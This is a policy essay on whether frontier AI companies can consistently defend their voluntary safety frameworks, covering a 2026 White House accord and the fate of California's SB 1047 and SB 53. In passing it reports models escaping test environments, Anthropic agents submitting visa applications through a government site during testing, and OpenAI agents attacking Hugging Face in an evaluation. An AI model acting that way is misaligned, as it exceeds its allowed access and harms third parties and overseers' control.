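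Amodei recognised the problem in September and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits, Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He suggested government mediation as an alternative. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also objected, in *Slippery slop*. She thinks that governments should enforce existing liability and consumer protection law, and that Congress should consider mandatory testing and breaking up the largest AI companies. She portrays Amodei as asking for self-policing, which is unfair because his essay called regulation the most effective method. Her objection does apply to the waiver,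 though, because without a regulator it would let the companies decide together how fast to compete, with nobody representing their customers.

Thomas proposes a compromise between a waiver and a government licence. Congress would require large AI developers to join an industry body similar to FINRA, to which American stockbrokers must belong. FINRA writes binding rules, inspects its members and can expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. Because Congress established this arrangement, more than 3,000 competing firms can follow common standards without antitrust liability. The AI body would be built from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that he says includes every major laboratory except xAI. It could suspend a model and fine its developer.

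This would supply the penalty that the prisoner's dilemma requires and let the companies' own experts help write the rules. But FINRA has thousands of members, and this body would have perhaps a dozen, each with a seat on the board and a lot of money at stake. Thomas admits that such a small membership concentrates power, and he relies on independent directors, protected whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to intervene.

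## How can the same companies go on defending their frameworks?

No such industry body exists yet, and American law still leaves most of the content of a safety framework to the company that writes it. The developers defend these frameworks while saying that voluntary measures are not enough. These positions are compatible, because a measure can help without being enough. But they conflict when a company's reason for calling voluntary measures inadequate also undermines its defense of its framework. For example, if voluntary promises fail because outsiders can't check them, a company can't reassure people with another promise that outsiders can't check.

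### Both positions in one text

In his 9 September post for OpenAI, Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", then promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't safeguard, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework".

"Required" is too strong, since OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and can rewrite it, as it was doing that summer. "As we have done before" is a better reason for trust, because OpenAI did pause some of its training in August. Lehane also listed safeguards that OpenAI had added for Astra, including monitoring of the model's full record of actions and written reasoning, and a "mandatory" alignment evaluation, which OpenAI requires of itself, before wider use inside the company.

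Amodei made a similar pair of claims in his essay of 30 November. He warned against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, but he also wrote that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" and that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As thezvi objects, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be done safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't. The promise to stop therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement, which he had just told readers not to rely on alone.

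He was more careful about Anthropic's new voluntary measures, which he called "first steps towards voluntarily following" the law he was proposing. One of them, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), requires staff to train and run especially sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. He offered these measures as evidence that Anthropic is sincere about the law, which he could do while still distrusting self-regulation.

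Two earlier statements are even easier to reconcile. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei, in his *New York Times* essay of June 2025, cited the policies that developers already published and asked for a law in case they stopped publishing them.

### The framework as a prototype

The companies and their allies defend the frameworks in four main ways, and the oldest defence is that the frameworks are trial versions of future law. Amodei said so at Bletchley in 2023, but the fullest argument is in Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), published shortly before he joined Anthropic. Karnofsky argues that nobody understands the main risks well, so early regulation could be badly designed, but research alone might take decades to settle the questions. He proposes borrowing a method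 from software companies, which release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use, and improve it as they learn. A company publishes a rough promise about what it will do if a model develops some dangerous ability, tries to keep it, notices what is wrong with it, and revises it.

On this view, calling a framework vague or thinly justified is not a strong criticism. Karnofsky thinks critics should ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

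The prototypes did influence the law. Companies invented the published safety framework, and California now requires large developers to have one. Government testing followed a similar path up to a point. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to submit models to the American and British AI safety institutes. In November 2024, just after the institutes published their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei told a summit in San Francisco that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", though he said this had to be done carefully. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reports that he described Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as part of a patchwork of voluntary guidelines. Three weeks before the summit, Anthropic's official paper had centred on disclosure. His remark is also hard to reconcile with his account in June 2026 that, until then,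 he had thought only transparency was possible.

The trouble with this defence is that companies can also make a prototype weaker when they revise it. Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 removed its promise to contain risk whatever its rivals did. By Karnofsky's first question, how often a company revises, that counts as healthy iteration just as much as a stronger promise would. His test also needs a question about why the company made the change. A company has good reason to drop a safeguard that doesn't work, but if it finds that a safeguard costs too much while rivals go without, it has found evidence for a law and learned little about managing risk.

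Karnofsky recognises a second limit when he warns the people who write these commitments not to confuse them with risk management in mature industries such as nuclear power. A company that asks critics to treat its framework as an early draft is therefore in a poor position to cite it as evidence that its next model is safe.

### The race to the top

Amodei's favourite defence is what he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that a company can do so and still succeed commercially, and so pushes its competitors to copy it. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers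 and the press sometimes have the same effect.

Some evidence besides Amodei's word suggests that competition for staff leads companies to match each other's safety commitments. OpenAI published its framework a few months after Anthropic's, sixteen companies promised at Seoul to write one, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer on embedded evaluators within a day. But governments hosted the Seoul pledge, so competition for staff can't be the only cause, and Amodei's account of recruiting is his own impression, which he has a strong interest in believing.

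thezvi suspects that some of the signals are false. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic knows that the company looks for people who share its outlook, and may name a safety practice for that reason. The rival then overestimates how much recruits care. His larger objection is that the strategy needs Anthropic to build the most advanced models, which spurs everyone else to build them faster too. Amodei admits this tension. He writes that a company in the lead can pull others up with more force, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. But he adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, which, as thezvi points out, weakens the case for leading. If Anthropic could get most of the effect from second place, it would be paying for a little more influence with a faster race.

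The mechanism also works only on what recruits can see, such as a published policy or a team of outside evaluators. They can't see whether staff followed the policy just before a release. The mechanism doesn't affect a company that doesn't compete for recruits or customers who care about safety. Amodei has such a company in mind when he says that one defector would be enough to endanger the public, so he can consistently believe in the race to the top and still want a law. He concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and says only that the race to the top counteracts it.

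He can't easily cite the race as a reason to trust Anthropic's framework in particular. A company that leads by example has the same influence when it retreats. By weakening its promise in February, Anthropic signaled to its rivals that a safety-minded company could drop a pledge to act alone and still recruit. Nobody has shown that any rival weakened its own commitments in response, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already taken rivals' conduct into account in their frameworks.

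### Making the company keep its word

A company can also answer that its framework is no longer merely voluntary, since California can penalise it under SB 53 for not keeping to it. Anthropic wants Congress to go further. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its June proposal would make the largest developers:

- publish a safety framework, and a report on each high-risk model;
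- publish a risk report at least every six months;
- report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days;
- hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

Anthropic already promises a risk report every three to six months, so that duty would require almost nothing new of it. Critics could call the proposal self-serving, but a sincere company would also make it, since the law would stop Anthropic from quietly dropping the practice and would make its competitors adopt it.

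The objection is that such a law enforces only what the company chose to promise, which favours vague promises. thezvi has the same worry about risk reports. He values the ones Anthropic and OpenAI have published, which he says often contain embarrassing or alarming facts, but he doesn't know how to write a requirement that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they wanted to.

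### Two documents

His example is Anthropic, which wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as a sign that Anthropic will make "one submission for the law" and a different one "for real" if it has to. He mentions this in passing and doesn't compare the two texts line by line, so his remark shows only that both documents exist and that a close reader of them thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy is the one that matters.

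The split matters because SB 53 penalises breaches of the compliance framework, not of the voluntary policy. Suppose Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish a risk report every six months, but promised in its compliance framework only to keep the public informed. If it then published nothing for a year, it would have broken its policy but not the framework, and California would have little to penalise. For promises made only in the voluntary policy, the public has just the company's word, as it did before SB 53.

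Anthropic has a decent reason to keep a second, plainer document for the regulator, because doing so may help keep its Responsible Scaling Policy candid. The policy includes ambitious goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments", and recommendations for the whole industry that no company could meet alone. If Anthropic could be fined over any sentence in the policy, its lawyers would cut it down to what the company was certain to achieve, and readers would lose the more useful document.

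But Anthropic's compliance framework is the enforceable document and its Responsible Scaling Policy is the ambitious one, and Anthropic would mislead people if it let them think that California enforces both. It could mostly remove the doubt by marking each promise in the policy that also appears in the framework. Any other developer that keeps a separate text for the state should have to meet the same standard.

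### Filling the gap

The last defence is that laws are slow. "Passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," Amodei wrote in September, according to The Indian Express, so companies should set standards together while legislators work. He thought embedded evaluators would help. They would have desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges, company laptops, and permissions mostly comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Lehane had made a similar case three days earlier, calling for voluntary standards as an immediate step outside government.

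This is the easiest of the four defences to accept, because the alternative to a weak safeguard this year may be no safeguard. The political risk is that a government that dislikes regulation can cite a visible voluntary scheme as a reason not to legislate. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the developers signed a voluntary scheme at the White House.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

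President Trump invited the executives to a lunch about AI safety, the industry's growth and new data centres, and they signed as it ended, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The name comes from an executive order of the same day that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures, and is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

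Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists who signed with Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the 2023 White House pledge, did not sign.

The signatories began by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of what follows. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

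1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or get access in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** with the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
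4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. The clause about hacking was clearly a response to cases, already disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four such cases.

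The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets up no certification. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it has no common auditor and no agreed testing method.

National Law Review still sees value in it, mainly in the third layer. Banks and listed companies have long accepted that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls, and if a government tried to prescribe every technical safeguard, its rules might be out of date within months. That is fair, but much depends on what the auditor has to assess. An auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended is measuring them against the company's own intentions, so a company that intended very little could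 pass.

The Accord is stronger on oversight than the earlier pledges but weaker on limits. The White House pledge of 2023, which Apple joined as the sixteenth company (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024), did not call for a board committee or an auditor of a company's controls. The Seoul text had a stopping rule, though a loose one. None of the Accord's four layers includes a threshold, a duty to stop or any limit on pace, although the executives were meeting because several of them had just said that AI was moving too fast. The layers also don't require a company to publish its audits or send them to the government.

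The signatories also conceded less about law than the companies had in 2023. The 2023 companies said they intended their commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the 2026 wording was "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", followed by a promise to carry out the steps whether or not the law required them. By signing this, the signatories did not admit that voluntary measures fall short.

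This was no change of position for Zuckerberg, who had not joined the call to slow down. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it was a step back from the calls for binding rules they had published that month. They may have reasoned that a weak agreement that included Meta and xAI was better than none. Amodei treated it that way in November, when, InfoCom reports, he welcomed the Accord but warned that one defector could still endanger the public. He was more generous when he wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, because an auditor hired for an assessment doesn't have the desk and badge that an embedded evaluator would.

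Did the Accord take the pressure off lawmakers? On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) contrasts the Accord with the president's action in June, when he had at least set up a voluntary scheme for government to examine models before release. Trump had rejected the slowdown before anyone signed the Accord, so it probably didn't change his mind. But it gave him a policy, signed by the companies, to name when people asked what he was doing about AI safety.

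### What has happened since

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Trump said he had formed it following the Accord, but El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the pledge.

Clayton has since sounded tougher than the text. In an interview on 17 October, reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said his approach built on the companies' commitments and the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. He cited Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. He said the government immediately told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems. "If your product does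 that, you are responsible," he said of models that hack into websites. If mandatory reporting follows, a voluntary agreement will have led to a binding rule, as the companies' defenders say it can.

US administration officials met the Accord's signers on 3 December, in the first meeting on carrying it out for which the White House has announced any deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Nobody has announced a consequence for missing a date. More than two months after the signing, the companies had agreed a timetable for the four layers, but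 the public had only the companies' own statements to show which of them already had any layer in place.

### When the two positions are consistent

Whether a company can consistently defend its framework depends on what it has admitted. A company that has said only that voluntary measures are a first step can do so without contradiction. One that has said competition would make it weaken its promises can still ask for trust, but only while its rivals act responsibly, and it should say so, as Anthropic's current policy roughly does. If a company concedes that outsiders can't tell whether it keeps its promises, its framework gives them no reason to trust it until someone independent has checked. Anthropic conceded this in 2024 but didn't offer a remedy until 2026, when it gave outside evaluators access, so its case was weaker in those two years than it sounded.

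Continued releases don't by themselves make the companies' positions inconsistent. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept launching frontier models that autumn, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, while calling for a slower pace. It adds that both said they meant to moderate the work, not stop it. Amodei had proposed the same thing, but without a figure for the pace, almost any release schedule would fit his proposal.

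It would be inconsistent, however, for a company to say that nobody should have to trust it and then decide which evidence its evaluators may publish, unless an outsider can confirm that the withheld material is a trade secret. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that this problem has already begun. It would also be inconsistent for a company to cite the Accord to Congress next year if it has let the December deadline pass without hiring an auditor.

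A company would be most seriously inconsistent if it used its framework to argue against a binding rule. Altman came close in May 2025, when he described OpenAI's testing to the Senate and asked for no regulation of models. A company can reasonably oppose a bill because it would work badly, but it is much harder to justify opposing one that would mainly require what the company's own framework already promises. A 2024 California bill was near enough to this that several developers had to explain their positions.

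## What did they do when California proposed a binding safety law in 2024?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. He called it a "light touch" measure that would write into law what the largest AI companies had already promised voluntarily, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. He also thought the promises were unreliable by themselves. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes him arguing in hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face.

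The Assembly passed the final version of the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model legally became its developer if it spent more than $10 million on at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

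The bill concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol would have had to describe the company's tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It would also have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, which would have prevented the easiest way around such a law, writing a protocol that makes only vague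 promises. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy and let the state's attorney general see the full one.

The developer also had to be able to stop training the model and to stop running every copy it controlled. Michigan Public (2024) called this a "kill switch". The requirement didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill's central rule would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer could have used such a model only to train it, reasonably evaluate it or comply with the law. This was close to the stopping rule in the Seoul pledge of three months earlier, but under the bill a court, rather than the company, could have decided how much risk was too much.

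The bill would not have required developers to get a licence or the state's permission to release a model. The attorney general could have sued after a release, or asked a court to order a developer to do or stop doing something before any harm occurred. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost just over the $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages, which would have been the larger threat in a catastrophe.

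In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully it had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similar models. The comparison would have given each company a reason to keep up with its rivals on safety, but it would have done less to stop all of them from lowering their standards together, although no single factor was conclusive.

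From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted report. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have to check who their customers were. Employees and contractors could report violations to the state without retaliation. They could also report a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover if they had reasonable cause to believe it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

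### Anthropic's amendments

On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state policy lead, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee under the heading "support if amended". Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as written and promised support only if the committee made every change the company asked for. It also denied that the private sector had "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively". This is close to an admission of strength 2, although Anthropic doesn't mention rivals in the letter.

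Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was. It said its leaders had spent months drafting its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. It suggested that the state instead require every large developer to publish a protocol, punish lies about it, and otherwise leave the contents to the company. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

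Dempsey defended that last point by arguing that a laptop manufacturer isn't responsible when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because a laptop can't refuse. A developer can train a model to refuse, so in Dempsey's view it owes the public a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This was a substantial concession from a company that would have been exposed to the lawsuits.

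Liability deters only companies that expect to be found at fault and can pay. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that companies that sincerely doubted a risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". But most of the danger would be to other people, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands.

On 15 August the committee passed the bill with significant amendments, which Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that reached the governor.

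| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, punish only a missing or ignored protocol, false statements, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Limited the main fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek an injunction for any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Did so |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing state agency |
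| Remove references to perjury | Removed them |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Removed them |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept them in |

The audit requirement had become stricter over the summer. Under the version that a California State Assembly committee analysed in June, audits would not have begun until 2028. The amendments didn't win over the rest of the industry either. On 23 August a coalition of trade groups wrote that the changes left "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns" untouched (CCIA, 2024).

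In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain" (Anthropic, 2024). He described the bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. Anthropic still disliked the injunctions, the state's power over auditors and the provisions it had failed to remove, but thought a careful administration could make the burden manageable. Fortune (2024) reported that the company declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill.

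Anthropic did not endorse SB 1047. It had promised in July to support the bill if all of its amendments were adopted, and only about half were, so it did not break that promise. But although the bill would bind Anthropic, the company told Governor Newsom, who could still veto it, that signing it would probably do more good than harm.

In his letter, Amodei also admitted that outsiders had "no way to verify" whether companies followed their safety plans, and that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its plan or its test results. He thought a law requiring honesty about both would be a major improvement with "very little downside". Ten weeks later, Anthropic published the admission about verification in *The Case for Targeted Regulation*.

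### OpenAI's opposition

On the same day, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the company supported the bill's focus on safe development but opposed the bill because the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that weapons risks are a national security matter for federal agencies with the expertise, and that states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thinly. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken America against China, and that SB 1047 might drive engineers and companies out of California. He thought states should concentrate on subjects such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and data centres.

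Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, as Kwon didn't argue that the safety protocols, the audits or the shutdown duty were bad policy. He mentioned the protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, a proposed body that would approve the state's rules on which models to cover, but only to say that a state shouldn't be in charge of such things.

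If OpenAI objected only to regulation by a state, it should have wanted a comparable federal law. But as Kwon described them, none of the three federal bills he said OpenAI supported would have obliged it to do anything. He wrote that Congress was considering bills to regulate frontier models, and his example was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which he said would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance. The other two bills were about access to research computing and AI education.

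He also cited the voluntary commitments of July 2023 as part of what the federal government was already doing about AI risk. OpenAI was using voluntary commitments to argue against a binding rule, which is hard to reconcile with believing that such commitments are not enough. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI also had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Musk

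In June, Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup quotes Google's claim that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a committee's list of positions that recorded Google as "opposed unless amended", Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed.

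Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter in June. He objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, and it feared being held responsible for what others did with them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political action fund, which sponsored the bill, replied that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences", GovTech reported.

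Microsoft sent legislators a long letter, but told KQED that it had no position on the bill, would prefer federal legislation, and would keep working with Wiener. In 2023 its president had asked the US Senate for licensing requirements. Transformer reported that all the major AI companies, including Microsoft and Anthropic, were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. Membership doesn't prove that a company agrees with its trade group on every bill, but it does let the company stay neutral in public while the group opposes one.

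Elon Musk was the only head of a frontier developer to support the bill outright. In late August, before the outcome was known, he posted on X that it was a "tough call" but that, "all things considered", California should pass it, because other technologies that put the public at risk are regulated. He did not comment on its provisions. The bill would have applied to xAI's largest models as well as OpenAI's.

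### What employees said

Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to the Improve the News headline *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. As with the 2026 petition on pacing, the signatures don't commit the companies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that year, gave a more pointed reason for supporting SB 1047. He told CalMatters, in remarks that The Markup published, that when money, power and reputation were at stake, the company shouldn't "be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". As an example, he said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that internal rules required. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly. Whether it would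 have depends on the model, because the bill's release duties covered only models above the size threshold, and its whistleblower clause covered smaller ones only if they posed a risk of critical harm.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI researchers, wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. OpenAI replied that they had misrepresented its position and that it wanted federal rules. Altman's record partly supports that reply, since he had asked the Senate for a federal agency and never for a state law. But his later testimony gives more support to the former employees' charge. When he next testified to the Senate, in May 2025, he didn't ask for any of the federal rules OpenAI had said it preferred.

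### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he mainly objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

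Newsom's point about small models had some merit. The state could have changed the threshold for computing operations from 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost would have remained, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. That is a reason to widen the bill, though, and Newsom's other main complaint was that it was already too broad. The blogger thezvi criticized regulating uses instead of models, arguing that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can reliably enforce limits on how people use it.

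Newsom began his letter by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wanted safety protocols with "clear and enforceable" consequences. He seems to have objected to this bill's method, although companies that opposed any state law got the result they wanted.

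After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for the analysis he had found missing, according to the California State Senate. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later tried again with SB 53.

### Which objections were about this bill?

Legislators could have changed the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks, the protection for contractors or the size threshold that Newsom objected to, and still had a bill that required developers to guard against catastrophe. Nearly all of Anthropic's remaining complaints in August were about details like these.

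OpenAI's objection, which Microsoft shared in a milder form, would apply to any state law on frontier models, however well written. OpenAI had dropped it by September 2026, when Lehane backed state laws until Congress acted and attributed the company's change of mind on some bills to the jump in capabilities. But more capable models make biological weapons and cyberattacks more of a national security matter, so Kwon's reasoning should have led OpenAI to oppose state laws more strongly. The more likely explanation is that the delay in Congress had become harder to defend. Amodei had already written to Newsom in 2024 that federal regulation might be best in theory but that Congress probably wouldn't act in time.

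Meta's complaint that the standards don't exist would count against any law requiring adequate safety in a new field. If legislators had to wait until the industry agreed on what was adequate, the industry would decide when regulation could start. Courts already apply "reasonable care" to new products without an agreed technical standard, though a company may learn only in court that it did too little. Anthropic made a narrower version of the same objection. It didn't want officials to write detailed rules before anyone knew what worked, but it accepted that a careless company should be liable for the result.

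The open-source objection is partly about the bill's drafting and partly about the principle of holding developers responsible for what others do with their models. SB 1047 wouldn't have required Meta to recall copies of Llama that others controlled, but it would have required reasonable care about foreseeable misuse of a covered model, including cheaply modified copies. Any law based on that principle would require the same. A company that publishes its weights would find that duty harder to meet because it can't withdraw the model or watch how people use it.

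### What they had asked for, and what they ask for now

SB 1047 was weaker than what Altman had asked the Senate for fifteen months earlier. He wanted a licence that an agency could revoke and tests that a model had to pass before release. The bill had neither, but its independent audits resembled his third proposal. A company that sincerely wanted a federal licence could still oppose a weaker state law, for instance if it feared the law would reduce pressure on Congress. Kwon didn't give that reason, and his letter doesn't mention licences.

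In his 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei also asked for more than the bill required, since he wanted outsiders to test models before release. Dempsey cites that testimony in the letter for its warning about the risks, but asks the state to leave the tests to the developers. Anthropic had therefore lowered its demands before SB 1047 was vetoed, so the veto can't be the reason.

By 2026 Anthropic's demands had risen again. In June it wanted rules to cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and penalties to be based on worldwide revenue. It still wanted developers to have 15 days to report incidents. In August 2024 Amodei had called the attorney general's power to get an injunction before any harm "a vector for overreach", but in November 2026 he asked Congress to let the government block the release, training or internal use of a dangerous model. SB 1047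 would have restricted internal use too. It would still have allowed the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI might have had to report the attack to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Anthropic's Amodei wrote to Newsom that stricter, prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and cited aerospace as an industry where they had worked. He proposed a law modelled on aviation 22 months later. In his letter, OpenAI's Kwon asked that any stricter rules be federal but set no other condition and no date. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules two years later.

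## Which state safety laws did they support in 2025 and 2026?

California enacted a law on frontier models a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois then enacted their own. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic helped to pass all three, and Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI "has supported" them. A company's support can help to pass a law only if it comes before the legislature votes or the governor signs.

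### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. About every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no specific standard for what companies disclose. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

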